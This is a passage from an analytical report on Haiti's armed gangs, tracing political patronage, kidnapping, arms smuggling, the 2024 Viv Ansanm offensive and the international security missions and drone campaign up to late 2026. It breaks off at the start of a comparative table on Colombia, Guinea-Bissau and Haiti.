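In Guinea-Bissau, traffickers paid politicians and officers for protection. In Haiti, politicians and business owners at first paid armed young men in the slums of Port-au-Prince to deliver votes, break up protests and guard warehouses. By 2023 importers were paying gangs for permission to use the road to the port, and a gang coalition had twice cut off the capital's main supply of fuel.

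### An army without pensions

Haitian leaders kept private armed groups long before 1995. After officers tried to overthrow the dictator François Duvalier in 1958, he built up a militia, the Tonton Macoutes, as a counterweight to the army. His son and successor fled in 1986, and the military government that followed disbanded the militia without disarming it. Within a few years, former Macoutes were working for new rulers.

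President Jean-Bertrand Aristide repeated the mistake with the army. A coup had removed him in 1991, seven months after he took office, and he returned in 1994 with the help of foreign troops. Fearing another coup, he disbanded the army in 1995, the year the new civilian police force began work. According to GI-TOC's 2022 timeline, *Evolution of gangs, armed groups and political violence*, the government did little about the soldiers' pensions or retraining, which drove more of them into armed groups.

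Young people in the poor districts that supported Aristide formed self-defence groups, called *baz* ("base"), against the former soldiers. Aristide's party, Fanmi Lavalas, turned some of them into an armed wing that Haitians called the *chimères*. In February 2004 a rebel group seized the city of Gonaïves, and Aristide soon left the country. So armed groups could help bring down a president long before Viv Ansanm existed, though they probably relied much more on political sponsors for money than it did.

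UN peacekeepers arrived in 2004 and began a campaign against the gangs in 2007. They and Haitian police units reduced violent crime in the worst parts of the capital. GI-TOC credits part of this reduction to René Préval, president from 2006 to 2011, who cleaned up the police. But most gang members kept their guns, and International Crisis Group's *New Gang Battle Lines Scar Haiti as Political Deadlock Persists* (2022) blames this partly on the lack of any successful programme to return them to civilian life.

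The earthquake of January 2010 undid some of the progress. Thousands of prisoners escaped from the National Penitentiary, and many gang leaders went back to their old neighbourhoods. Younger gangs, less interested in politics and readier to fight for territory, displaced many of the self-defence groups. Many Haitians were glad when the UN mission left in 2017, because its peacekeepers had accidentally started a cholera outbreak that killed more than 10,000 people, and had made hundreds of women and girls pregnant and then abandoned them. But the police now had to hold back the gangs alone.

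### What the patrons bought

The armed groups could offer politicians access to voters in crowded neighbourhoods. GI-TOC's *Gangs of Haiti* lists the election services they sold. They handed out leaflets, bribed or threatened voters, and raised campaign money by extorting local businesses. They also stuffed ballot boxes, wrecked polling stations where their candidate was likely to lose, and broke up opponents' rallies. International Crisis Group's *Haïti : démanteler l’alliance meurtrière des gangs* (2025) reports that politicians at first gave them generators for street lighting and junior government jobs in return, and later cash and weapons as well. Business owners hired gangs to guard their premises or sabotage competitors.

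The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti, four investigators who report to the Security Council, named some of the patrons in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2023). It reported that Michel Martelly, president from 2011 to 2016, had funded or armed several gangs and created one, Base 257, which was later used to keep anti-government demonstrations out of Pétion-Ville, a wealthy part of the capital. In a video, a gang leader claimed that Martelly had given a police rifle to the gang's previous leader.

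The Panel also said it had evidence that Reynold Deeb, a leading importer, had paid gang members to protect his goods. Several of its sources said he had used gangs to stop customs officers inspecting his containers. From September to December 2019, opponents of President Jovenel Moïse tried to force him out by shutting down the country. Business figures supported them, and the Panel said Deeb was one of these. It said he then bribed members of parliament, who paid gang leaders to clear the streets for his merchandise.

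These findings rest largely on confidential interviews and were written to inform decisions about sanctions, so they are not criminal verdicts. A gang leader may also have his own reasons to implicate a former president. The evidence that patrons gave gangs money, guns and impunity in return for votes and violence is stronger than the evidence against any one patron, because the Panel, GI-TOC and International Crisis Group all describe this exchange.

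### La Saline and the G9

In 2018 Haitians began protesting over PetroCaribe, a scheme that had let the government buy Venezuelan oil on credit and spend the savings on development. Auditors later concluded that officials had mismanaged about $2 billion. In November 2018 gang members killed 71 people over several days in La Saline, a poor district near the centre of Port-au-Prince and an opposition stronghold.

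The Panel cites Haitian investigators who concluded that three former officials were involved, including a former mayor of the capital and a former head of administration at the interior ministry. GI-TOC reports allegations that members of the government provided money, weapons, police uniforms and official vehicles for this and other attacks. International Crisis Group counts at least 240 dead in La Saline and two similar massacres. Moïse and his allies denied any involvement. GI-TOC thinks the massacres slowed the protests, as a sponsor in government would have wanted.

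The investigators also implicated Jimmy Chérizier, known as Barbecue. He had served in a police unit that fought gangs and, for several months of that service, had also led a gang called Delmas 6. The police dismissed him after the massacre.

In June 2020 nine of the capital's strongest gangs, including Delmas 6, formed an alliance called the G9. Gang leaders had been discussing such a union since 2018. A spokesman for the government's disarmament commission acknowledged that the commission had urged the gangs to unite, because it expected one command to be easier to negotiate with than many small groups. That expectation was reasonable, but the alliance also allowed the gangs to put joint pressure on the government.

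The G9 attacked gangs that refused to join. The following month Gabriel Jean-Pierre, a gang leader in the slum of Cité Soleil, united these gangs in a rival coalition, the G-Pèp. Both sides then raced to recruit men, buy guns and find new income. GI-TOC links the G9 to Moïse's party and the G-Pèp, more loosely, to the opposition. Chérizier became the G9's spokesman, and many accounts call him its leader. International Crisis Group thinks his fame led people to believe, wrongly, that he was the G9's military commander. Several of Crisis Group's sources described another founder, Iscard Andrice, as the alliance's real strategist.

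### Ransoms and roadblocks

Kidnapping gave the gangs money that no patron controlled. Human rights organisations counted more than 1,200 kidnappings in 2021, almost twice as many as in 2020 and five times as many as in 2019. Haitian and UN police recorded 2,441 victims between January 2022 and June 2023, or about 136 a month, and many families never reported a kidnapping. Ransoms known to the Panel ranged from $7,000 to $500,000 and were highest for foreigners and prominent Haitians. One gang, 400 Mawozo, may have carried out up to 80 percent of the kidnappings between June and September 2021. That October it seized 17 missionaries from the United States and Canada.

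Gangs also made money from the roads. By July 2023, the gang 5 Segond was hijacking about ten freight trucks a month on the main highway north of the capital, twice as many as the previous autumn, and charging $1,000 to $3,000 for each. That came to about $30,000 a month at most, less than a single prominent hostage might bring. Regular payments for safe passage were probably worth much more, since GI-TOC estimated that gangs made at least $60 million a year from container transport. The G9 controlled the area around the public port and the roads leading to it, and Deeb and other big importers paid to pass.

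Gangs also took money from markets, bus stations, schools and businesses. They charged residents for water and electricity without supplying either. This income was more dependable than ransoms, and it increased whenever a gang took another neighbourhood.

### Guns at ten times the American price

Most of the guns in Haiti come from the United States, directly or through the Dominican Republic. A semi-automatic rifle that costs $500 to $700 in the United States sells for about $2,500 in the Dominican Republic and $5,000 to $8,000 in Haiti. At those prices, a smuggler can make a good profit on a few rifles hidden in a shipment of second-hand goods from Miami. The Panel calls this "ant trafficking" because many people each move small quantities. The largest firearms seizure it identified between January 2022 and mid-2023 involved only 23 weapons.

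This trade is hard to stop. US customs officers intercepted 59 guns bound for Haiti between January 2020 and July 2023, while estimates of civilian-held guns there range from 291,000 to 600,000. Both estimates are rough, but even the lower one is almost 5,000 times the number intercepted. Corrupt customs officials let weapons through the ports. Haitian police also declared nearly 2,500 of their own firearms lost or stolen between 2012 and 2023, and some officers sold their guns and ammunition.

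At these prices, a gang needed a large income to arm itself well. A ransom of $500,000 would buy 60 to 100 rifles. The richest gangs dealt directly with suppliers in the United States and tried to buy heavier weapons. The Panel obtained footage of two gangs with belt-fed machine guns, and by 2023 it judged that the gangs had more firepower than the police.

In October 2022 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo that applied only to people it had named. Almost a year later it had named only Chérizier, so other Haitian gang leaders could buy guns without breaking the embargo. The Panel found that even Chérizier's coalition was regularly restocking its ammunition.

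### How the gangs gained leverage

The Panel's account of Petite Rivière, a district in the farming region of Artibonite, shows how a patron could lose control. Prophane Victor armed young men there to secure his election to parliament in 2016, and they later formed a gang called Gran Grif. He supported the gang until 2020, when they fell out over election promises he had not kept. Without his support, Gran Grif became the largest gang in the region. In January 2023 it attacked a police station in the town of Liancourt and killed six officers. The Panel says Victor has supported rival gangs and self-defence groups since falling out with Gran Grif.

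A gang that depends on a politician for guns can hardly refuse his orders. Once it can buy guns with ransom money, it still needs him to keep its members out of prison, but that protection matters less as the police and courts stop working. In June 2022, the gang 5 Segond seized the capital's main courthouse, and it still held it more than a year later. In August 2023, only 1,892 of Haiti's 11,816 prisoners had been convicted of a crime.

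But the patrons still needed the gangs. Importers' trucks had to use roads that gangs controlled, and candidates' voters lived behind gang barricades. GI-TOC estimated in 2022 that gangs controlled more than 3.5 million voters. That figure probably overstates their power, since it seems to include every eligible voter in districts where gangs had taken hold. But candidates would still have needed a gang's permission to campaign in many of those districts.

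The lack of elections also weakened the patrons' influence. Haiti has held no national or local elections since 2016, and politicians who are not campaigning have less reason to pay for votes. The Panel adds that foreign sanctions changed the behaviour of some political and business figures. By 2023 Canada had sanctioned 25 Haitians and the United States nine. Sanctions may have made patrons more cautious, but by then the gangs had their own income and could survive without patrons' money. Sanctions may even have encouraged gangs to rely on crime, though nobody has measured this effect.

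Le Cour Grandmaison, Oliveira and Herbert wrote in *A critical moment* (2024; passage reproduced by the Dominican website DR1, 2024) that gangs had gone from depending on patronage to being "violent entrepreneurs" who could turn control of territory into a form of government. They added that some members of the elite were still colluding with the gangs.

The gangs were therefore only partly independent. International Crisis Group found in 2022 that they still took money from businessmen and relied on politicians to protect them from the law. The Panel warned a year later that a patron could revive a dormant relationship at short notice. GI-TOC still described gang leaders in 2026 as brokers who work within Haiti's political and economic system. But a gang with its own money could choose among patrons, and International Crisis Group found that gangs increasingly allied with whoever offered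 the most.

### Two fuel blockades

Early on 7 July 2021, foreign mercenaries shot President Moïse dead at his home. Investigators have not attributed the murder to a Haitian gang, but the gangs benefited from the struggle over who should succeed him. Ariel Henry became acting prime minister with the support of foreign diplomats, while a coalition of parties and civil society groups challenged his right to govern. Critics of the G9 said Moïse had protected it. A few days after his death, its armed men marched through Port-au-Prince in tribute to him, and Chérizier promised to avenge him.

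On 17 October 2021 G9 gunmen forced Henry and his guards to flee a public ceremony. Later that day they blocked access to Varreux, the country's largest fuel terminal, and Chérizier demanded that Henry resign. The blockade lasted almost a month. Henry stayed in office, but his government negotiated with the G9 to get fuel moving again and never published the terms.

Gangs blocked the fuel terminal again in mid-September 2022. Water, food and medical supplies ran short and hospitals lost power, according to International IDEA (2022), an intergovernmental organisation that tracks the state of democracy. On 2 October the health ministry announced a new cholera outbreak. The blockade gave the gangs influence far beyond the districts they occupied, because hospitals and water suppliers across the country depended on the terminal.

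Moïse had ruled by decree after Haiti failed to hold elections in 2019. By July 2022 the lower house was empty and only a third of the Senate's seats were filled. The last senators' terms expired in January 2023, leaving the country with no elected officials.

### A shrinking police force

The police were the only force that could realistically fight the gangs, since Moïse had revived the army but it could do very little. Official counts of police officers fell in 2022 and 2023:

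| Date | Officers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Under 16,000 | In May the police chief said more than 1,000 had recently abandoned their posts |
| June 2023 | 14,087 | About 4,000 were available for any 12-hour shift |
| End of 2023 | 13,196 | 891 fewer than in June |

The table probably understates the decline, because the count for June 2023 included firefighters, the coastguard and many officers who had deserted, gone abroad or become bodyguards. Gangs killed 36 officers between January and mid-August 2023, far too few to explain the fall in numbers. Most of the loss must have come from officers leaving, and the police chief blamed poor working and living conditions for the desertions in 2022.

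The UN suggests 2.2 police officers for every 1,000 people. For Haiti, that would mean about 26,000 officers, roughly twice as many as it had on paper.

Many of the officers who stayed were compromised. One expert told International Crisis Group that about 40 percent of officers had direct or indirect connections with gangs, though this is a single estimate. Some formed these ties for money, while others lived in gang territory and expected to be killed if they resisted.

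In April 2023 a crowd in Port-au-Prince seized 14 gang members from police custody and burned them alive. The killings started a vigilante movement called Bwa Kale, which had killed 479 alleged gang members by July. Kidnappings fell for a time, and fear of lynching discouraged young men from joining gangs. But the vigilantes also killed people with no connection to gangs, and most of the dead men's weapons stayed in circulation. During four days in April, when crowds killed about 150 people, the police recovered only eight guns. The Panel pointed out that two of the capital's gangs had begun as self-defence groups.

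### Warnings and a request for troops

In 2021 a professor whom gangs had driven from his home told GI-TOC that conditions would probably get worse in the coming years unless somebody acted. In July 2022 International Crisis Group warned that the gangs would keep growing stronger until Haiti's politicians agreed on a legitimate government. That October GI-TOC reported that gangs were challenging their subordinate role.

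That month, during the second fuel blockade, Henry asked for foreign troops. Many Haitians doubted the idea because of the UN's record in their country, and the opposition feared that a foreign force would keep Henry in power. In December, International Crisis Group's *Haiti's Last Resort* (2022) advised foreign governments to prepare a mission only if Haitian politicians firmly supported it and promised to form a transitional government. Henry and some of his opponents signed an agreement that month to hold elections in 2023, but none took place.

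On 8 December 2022 the UN's humanitarian coordinator warned that gangs controlled an estimated 60 percent of the capital, according to LatinNews. In July 2023 the UN reported to the Security Council that gang violence was still escalating and spreading (UN 2023). The Panel warned in September that the police could not retake territory from the gangs. *Human Rights and the Rule of Law in Haiti* (2023), by the human rights group IJDH, described a "governance collapse" and cited a UN count of at least 3,960 people killed between January and November.

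Kenya offered to lead a mission at the end of July 2023, and the Security Council authorised it in October, a year after Henry's request. The mission was to operate outside UN command, support the Haitian police against the gangs, and protect important infrastructure and main roads. The first Kenyan officers did not arrive until June 2024, four months after the gangs began their joint offensive. The UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2024) cited the mission's delay and the stalled political transition as reasons gangs had been free to expand.

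### The first Viv Ansanm

Kenya's offer to send police gave rival gangs a common enemy. In August 2023 Chérizier warned that the G9 and the G-Pèp would fight the Kenyans together if they came into poor districts and started shooting. The two sides had already begun to make peace in places. Local mediators arranged a truce between several gangs in late 2022, and in July 2023 a priest helped broker another between leaders of the two coalitions. Kenya's offer probably sped up the gangs' cooperation but did not start it.

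In September 2023 the gangs announced Viv Ansanm. *New Violent Attacks Reveal that Criminal Gangs Have No Intention* (Numa, 2023) dates the announcement to a joint march on 18 September, while *Viv Ansanm* (2024), by ACLED, which tracks political violence, gives 22 September. The gangs promised to protect civilians, but their main aim was to remove Henry. "Our fight will be with weapons," Chérizier said, according to *Haitian gangs call for armed overthrow of government as chaos escalates* (The Irish Times, 2023).

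Henry dismissed the alliance, saying that gangs could no more live together than a pumpkin could produce a calabash. At first he seemed right. Within days, members of the G9 killed one of their own leaders, known as Tyson, and gangs fought over his territory. The death of Iscard Andrice then strained relations further, and gang violence reached its highest level in more than two years.

But the leaders stayed in touch through a shared messaging group, where they discussed a non-aggression pact and a common front against the authorities. International Crisis Group attributes this mainly to their fear of the Kenyan-led mission. In a briefing on 5 January 2024, it warned that the gangs might unite to fight the mission. The gangs attacked together less than two months later, before the mission had arrived.

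## Haiti, 2024–2026: the gang coalition's offensive and the attempt to reverse it

Prime Minister Ariel Henry was in Kenya when the gangs began their offensive in Port-au-Prince. A Kenyan court had ruled in January 2024 that the country could not send police to Haiti without a reciprocal agreement, and the two governments signed one on 1 March, the day after the offensive began. *A catastrophic human rights situation from January to March 2024* (2024), by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH, reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, expected a payment of $230 million.

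### The offensive of February and March 2024

In January and February the capital's gangs mostly fought one another over territory. On 29 February most of the rival groups joined forces as Viv Ansanm and turned on the state, saying they meant to remove the government, according to BINUH (2024). They attacked police stations across the city, and that weekend they stormed the country's two biggest prisons. EEPA, a Belgian research group, reported that more than 4,700 prisoners escaped, while Security Council Report, which follows the Council's work, gave a figure of at least 3,800. Even the lower figure is about a third of the prisoners Haiti had held the previous August. EEPA also reported that five police officers died and that attackers set fire to two police stations.

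The finance minister, standing in for Henry, declared a state of emergency. Gunmen attacked the National Palace and the port authority, which has the country's largest container yards. On 4 March they tried to seize the international airport, and airlines cancelled their flights. Henry's chartered plane landed in Puerto Rico instead. The airport stayed closed for almost three months, according to GI-TOC. On 11 March Henry announced in a video that he would resign once a transitional council was in place, and the council took over in April.

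International Crisis Group's *Undoing Haiti's Deadly Gang Alliance* describes the siege as the trigger for Henry's resignation, but he was already weak. The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti notes that Haitians had been protesting against the government for weeks before the offensive. On the day he agreed to resign, the foreign diplomats he depended on were meeting in Jamaica to plan a transition. They had supported him through two fuel blockades, however, and withdrew their support only when he could not land in the capital.

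### Why attacking everywhere at once worked

Even with only about 4,000 officers on a shift nationwide, Haiti's police could probably have defended any one of these places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 are on duty in the capital, with 40 at each of 20 sites and 200 in reserve. If 150 gunmen attack one site, its guards only have to hold out until the reserve arrives and gives the police a 240 to 150 advantage. But if groups of 150 attack five sites at once, dividing the reserve equally leaves 80 officers against 150 gunmen at each site, while sending all of it to one site probably means losing the other four. The gangs can win with 750 men against 1,000 because they choose where to attack, while the police have to guard every site.

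The officers at an isolated station can work this out too. Once they know no help is coming, they have good reason to leave before the gunmen arrive.

The alliance also made more gunmen available for attacks, because the truce let gangs leave fewer men at home. Before the truce, a gang that sent most of its men to attack a prison might have lost its own streets to a neighbour.

The police did better when the attacks slowed. During a few days of relative calm in early March, they retook the main port and reinforced the airport walls, according to CEPR, a think tank in Washington. This suggests that they had been stretched across too many sites, not simply too weak to fight.

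### Constraint or conquest?

Henry's removal is hard to classify under Lessing's distinction between a war of constraint and a rebellion. Rebels often want to bring down a head of government, but they usually mean to install one of their own, and no gang leader claimed Henry's job. Chérizier spoke vaguely of a chance to "change the system", and in the same speech asked Haitians to forgive everyone in Viv Ansanm for what they had done.

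The demand makes more sense as an attack on a policy, because Henry was returning from arranging the foreign mission that the gangs feared. In March 2024, International Crisis Group wrote that the gangs had united to take over key sites and deter the mission. The conditions for violent lobbying were also in place, since the gangs were united and could still hope to keep the mission from deploying.

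The offensive did little to keep out the Kenyan-led security mission. Kenya paused its deployment until Haiti had a new government, but the transitional council also wanted the mission, and the first officers landed in June. The next year the Security Council authorised a much larger force. Similarly, the most famous murders by Colombia's traffickers in the 1980s led presidents to extradite more people.

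If the gangs had fought mainly to remove Henry, violence should have fallen once he left, and for a time it did. UN figures reported in The Independent imply that the number of people killed or injured fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2024, then rose by 27 percent in the third. But the gangs may have slowed down because they had already taken the easiest places to capture. The third-quarter increase also came just after the Kenyans arrived, when police operations against the gangs killed at least 669 people. So the timing is compatible with a war of constraint but is not strong evidence for one.

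By late 2025 the gangs' demands had grown to include amnesty and political recognition, according to an International Crisis Group report summarised in Ground News' *New Report Details How Haitian Gangs Seek Political Power Through Populism*. An amnesty fits Lessing's theory because it would change the law and leave the state in place. The families of Escobar's hostages had asked for one on his behalf. Recognition goes further, since it would give the gangs a say in who governs. In the third quarter of 2026, BINUH reported that gangs had murdered people who had denounced gang leaders' attempts to interfere in the coming election.

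Gang leaders now say they are defending the poor against a predatory elite, much of which used to pay them. Many poor Haitians have reason to resent that elite, but the gangs' treatment of the poor makes the claim hard to believe. In August 2026 gangs beheaded at least 19 people, 12 of them elderly women, in Cité Soleil, one of the poorest parts of the capital.

Lessing's theory is least helpful in explaining why the gangs seized territory. They took over neighbourhoods and roads because they could tax them, whether or not the government changed any policy. They were trying to constrain the national government while conquering parts of the country, and each effort helped the other. Lessing's argument that foreign governments would never accept criminals as rulers may explain why the gangs did not claim the presidency. The US government lists Viv Ansanm as a terrorist organisation, so a cabinet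 that openly included its leaders would have trouble getting aid.

### What kept former rivals together

The gangs stayed united even after the Kenyan-led mission proved weak. ACLED found that fighting among them fell notably after February 2024, which left them free to make money, expand into new areas and resist the police. Each gang could therefore gain from peace with its neighbours even when no foreign force threatened it.

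Gangs could also join the alliance without handing over their territory or taking orders about everyday business. According to a US intelligence profile from December 2025, the two coalitions that merged to form it were groups of semi-autonomous gangs, each with its own leader and area.

In 2026 the peace broke down in parts of the capital. From April to June, rival gangs fought over territory and illegal income in Cité Soleil and the plain north-east of the city. According to BINUH, the clashes killed 463 people and forced more than 18,000 from their homes, a level of violence not seen in these areas since at least early 2024.

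The last Kenyan troops had left in April and their replacements did not start patrolling until June, so the gangs had less reason to fear foreigners, but Haitian forces were putting them under great pressure. Security operations between December and February had killed 1,343 suspected gang members, according to UN News' *SECURITY COUNCIL LIVE* (2026). If a common enemy were enough to hold the alliance together, this pressure should have done so. Perhaps the gangs were fighting over a shrinking income, as officers in Bissau may have done before the killings of 2009, but there is no good data on what each gang was earning.

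### Deaths, displacement and territory

The first quarter of 2024 was the deadliest since the UN began monitoring gang violence in Haiti. The violence stayed high, and the number of people who had fled their homes more than quadrupled:

| Period | People killed | Displaced people | Gang control of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 1,104 | More than 350,000 by March 2024 | About 80 percent |
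| July to September 2025 | 1,247 | About 1.4 million | About 90 percent |
| April to June 2026 | 1,408 | Nearly 1.47 million in May | 72 percent in April, according to the police |
| July to September 2026 | 1,167 | Nearly 1.5 million in October | No comparable figure |

The death counts come from BINUH and include suspected gang members killed by the police or their allies. The estimates of territory are much rougher. Displacement is probably the best guide to how ordinary Haitians have fared. About one in eight has had to leave home, and half of the displaced are children.

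*Gang Governance and State Erosion in Haiti* (Perkins, 2026) reports at least 4,384 deaths in the first nine months of 2025. Deaths in the third quarter of 2026 were only 6 percent lower than a year earlier, but the causes had changed. Security operations accounted for just over half of the people killed or injured, and gangs for a little under half.

Gangs killed or injured roughly a third fewer people in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but they became more violent outside Cité Soleil and the plain. The war there had accounted for 719 casualties in the second quarter, more than the whole decline. In July and August, gangs killed at least 105 people in two attacks on Kenscoff, in the hills above the capital, including more than 36 whom they shot in a church courtyard.

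### Why the Kenyan-led mission fell short

The mission was meant to have 2,500 personnel. The first Kenyan contingent, in the summer of 2024, had about 400 officers, and the mission never grew to much more than 1,000. Even if all of them had been on duty at once, they would have added only about a quarter to the number of Haitian police on a shift. They could join a raid or guard a road, but there were too few of them to occupy a neighbourhood after clearing it.

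The mission was short of money because it relied on voluntary contributions, and governments that praised it in the Security Council didn't have to contribute. Ruto complained in September 2025 that most of its vehicles were second-hand and kept breaking down, sometimes leaving officers stranded in dangerous places. The mission's mandate was also narrow, limited to supporting a police force that was itself too small.

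Early in 2025, International Crisis Group (2025) reported that infighting among politicians had paralysed Haiti's transitional government and made the gangs stronger. The transitional council replaced its first prime minister after less than six months.

By July 2025 gangs held more of the capital than they had when the Kenyans arrived. They might have taken more without the mission, but nobody can measure that. That summer the gangs stopped advancing within the capital and lost some neighbourhoods, according to HaitiLibre's *3rd quarter 2025, 1,247 people killed and 710 injured (report)* (2025). The police and their contractors had begun using explosive drones in March, so the mission does not deserve all the credit. Meanwhile, the gangs kept spreading in rural areas.

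### The Gang Suppression Force

On 30 September 2025 the Security Council voted to turn the mission into the Gang Suppression Force (GSF). The new force may have up to 5,500 soldiers and police officers and 50 civilians, more than twice the planned strength of the old one. It can fight gangs without waiting for the Haitian police to lead. A new UN office supplies its logistics, which should make it less dependent on donations, though governments still have to volunteer the troops.

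In June 2026 the force's head, Jack Christofides, set out its objectives in a letter to the Council. According to Security Council Report, the GSF hopes by 30 September 2028 to have ended gang control of territory, secured critical infrastructure, and left the Haitian authorities able to contain gang violence. The aim is therefore to contain the gangs, since some would remain even if the force fully succeeded.

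The force grew slowly:

| Date | GSF troops in Haiti |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | 1,083 |
| 12 October 2026 | 1,563 |
| 18 October 2026 | More than 2,000 |

More than nine months after the vote, the GSF was about the size of the mission it had replaced. The Dominican foreign minister called the obstacle "purely logistical", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Assesses Road to Elections, Stability in Haiti* (2026). The American representative asked other countries for aircraft to bring in troops. The force ran its first operation on 21 June in Tabarre, in the east of the capital, where it detained several suspects, removed barricades and destroyed hundreds of petrol bombs.

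By October its troops had clashed with gangs 15 times in a month, up from two. Christofides told the Council that the troops still lacked transport, vehicles, communications and surveillance equipment, according to HaitiLibre's *BINUH and GSF report the situation in Haiti to the Security Council*. He also complained that the local justice system had released 18 of 26 recently arrested suspects. The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026) reports that the US embassy announced an airlift of 600 tons of equipment for the force at the end of the month. The equipment will help the GSF on patrol but won't stop the justice system from releasing suspects.

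### A government without elections

The transitional council's mandate expired on 7 February 2026. Its powers passed to the Council of Ministers under the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, a businessman whom the transitional council had appointed in November 2024.

In May 2026 Haiti planned to vote on 30 August. The electoral council later moved the first round to 13 December, and in August Fils-Aimé promised that the election would take place in 2026 "no matter what", according to Jamaica Observer's *Haitian PM reiterates elections will take place this year* (2026). In early October officials postponed the election indefinitely. By then, only 759,257 of an estimated 6.5 million eligible voters were on the voter lists.

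On 19 October the head of BINUH, Carlos Ruiz Massieu, warned that setting new dates without checking that they were feasible would damage public confidence. Nine days later the electoral council chose 18 July 2027 for the first round and 4 October for the run-off, as Xinhua's *Haiti delays presidential election to July 2027* (2026) reports. The council has registered more than 35 parties and groups and 3,500 candidates. But candidates cannot campaign freely where gangs kill people for speaking up, and many voters no longer live near where they used to vote.

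Holding the election while gangs control many districts would let them influence the result, but delaying it further until the gangs have gone would keep unelected ministers in power. Henry's critics also objected that he was unelected.

### Six forces and a drone campaign

By late 2026, six forces were fighting the gangs: the national police, the small army, the Gang Suppression Force (GSF), a Salvadoran contingent, foreign contractors and the nature-reserve brigade. No single commander directed all of them.

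On 18 October, gangs attacked one of the GSF's armoured vehicles and four Salvadoran soldiers went missing. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, who is known for jailing tens of thousands of suspected gang members at home, then sent about 2,500 troops, more than the entire GSF had in mid-October. ABC News' *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs* (2026) reports that the troops follow Bukele's orders and that in November they attacked the homes of two of Haiti's most powerful gang leaders, known as Jeff and Lanmò San Jou, without killing either man.

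The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater. They are part of a task force with the Haitian police that uses small drones carrying explosives. ICTJ's *Human Rights Watch Details Deaths and Injuries of Police Drone Attacks* (2026) reports the most detailed outside count, in which Human Rights Watch found that drones had killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* (2026) gives the number of strikes as 141. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults whom the researchers did not believe to be gang members. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch studied videos of the attacks and said some appeared to be "deliberate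 extrajudicial killings".

Those 60 deaths are about 5 percent of the total. Other counts of civilian harm are higher, partly because they also cover ground operations. BINUH found that 148 (about 18 percent) of the 808 people killed or injured in security operations between July and early October 2026 had no connection to gangs. Reuters' *Haiti police operation kills 34 suspected gang members in capital* (2026) reports a UN estimate that more than 2,250 people, including more than 300 civilians, died in security operations in the first nine months of 2026.

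Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) reports a more serious accusation from relatives of the dead and from gang members, who say the contractors' drones alone have killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have a motive to say this, and relatives may not know or admit that someone had joined a gang. But officials also have a motive to call a dead man a gang member, and outsiders can rarely investigate in gang-controlled districts. The UN figures support a claim that hundreds of civilians have died in security operations as a whole, but the evidence that drones killed that many is much weaker.

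The distinction between gang members and civilians also hides some of the harm. In August 2026, at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 died in fighting with security forces in Gressier, west of the capital. A gang had forced them to join, so they were its victims as well as its members. BINUH also documented 44 cases in which police officers allegedly executed people or tried to, up from 14 in the previous quarter.

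### Martissant and Carrefour

The main road from Port-au-Prince to southern Haiti runs through Martissant and then Carrefour. After gangs seized Martissant in June 2021, travellers had to pay a toll, risk gunfire or use back roads. According to a 2023 UN report, gangs along this stretch had demanded about $380 from people passing through.

On 10 November 2026 the police, the army and the task force carried out an operation in Martissant, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Opérations des forces de l’ordre à Martissant* (2026). They launched a bigger one on 19 November, with armoured vehicles and explosive drones. The police said they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members and that no officers or civilians had been hurt. Reuters confirmed that a police video of a collapsing building came from Martissant, but this does not confirm the police's account of who was killed or hurt. It would be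 surprising if nobody else was hurt when explosives brought down a building in a residential district.

The offensive reached Carrefour on 2 December. Haitian police and coastguards, Salvadoran troops and Vectus Global retook a power plant and the coastguard's headquarters overnight, according to ABC News. On the same day the GSF announced 40 arrests in Sarthe, just north of the airport. The gangs were now under attack in the south-west and the north at about the same time, a problem similar to the one they had created for the police in 2024. A gang that sent men to help an ally would have fewer left to defend its own streets.

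Some Haitians posted videos of the attack on Carrefour and cheered. Le Nouvelliste's *Les gangs vont-ils perdre des territoires conquis ?* (2026) had reported in late November that the gangs' grip seemed to be loosening "little by little". Gang leaders appeared less often in videos and looked grim when they did, and several sources said the leaders were terrified of drones. Parts of Delmas and Tabarre had become calmer earlier in the year. Together with the recaptured sites, these signs are good evidence that the gangs have lost ground in the capital.

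It is less clear whether the state can hold the territory it retakes. Security forces drove gangs out of Bel Air and La Saline earlier in 2026, but gang members gradually returned during the summer. An attacker can choose one district at a time, but the police have to guard every district they retake. They are still short of officers, so their successes could leave them as thinly spread as they were in February 2024. The Salvadorans can fill some of the gaps for now, but Bukele can withdraw them at any time.

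The gangs have also moved some of their violence elsewhere. In the second quarter of 2026 BINUH recorded armed raids in the South-East department for the first time, and in the third quarter gangs attacked places in the South-East and Artibonite that had largely escaped their violence before. Kidnappings for ransom rose from 57 in the first quarter to 81 in the second and 137 in the third. Gangs that can no longer collect tolls on a road may be taking hostages instead, although the figures do not show which gangs were responsible.

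Diego Da Rin, the International Crisis Group's Haiti analyst, warned in December 2025 that beating the gangs militarily would bring "little more than a pause in the battle" unless they were also dismantled, prevented from recruiting and cut off from powerful people, according to the Miami Herald. In May 2026 the UN Secretary-General set out options for disarming gang members and returning them to civilian life. The cheapest was a 12-month programme costing $13.5 million, but he recommended one lasting several years and costing between $100 million and $150 million. By mid-July the Security Council had not discussed any of the options.

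## What the three breakdowns had in common, and how far that predicts others

Containment failed under several of the same conditions in Colombia, Guinea-Bissau and Haiti. Some had lasted for a decade, while others appeared only a few months before the breakdown or at the same time.

How much warning each condition gave depends on the date chosen for the breakdown. The table uses June 1991 for Colombia, when the assembly voted to ban extradition, July 2005 for Guinea-Bissau, when Vieira won the presidency, and February 2024 for Haiti, when the gangs attacked together. Earlier dates are also reasonable for Colombia, where the extradition treaty was already unenforceable in 1987, and for Haiti, where gangs held more than half of Port-au-Prince by the end of 2022. Using them would shorten the warning times by four years for Colombia and by more than one year for Haiti.

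| Condition, and how long before the breakdown an outsider could have seen it | Colombia | Guinea-Bissau | Haiti | Present in |
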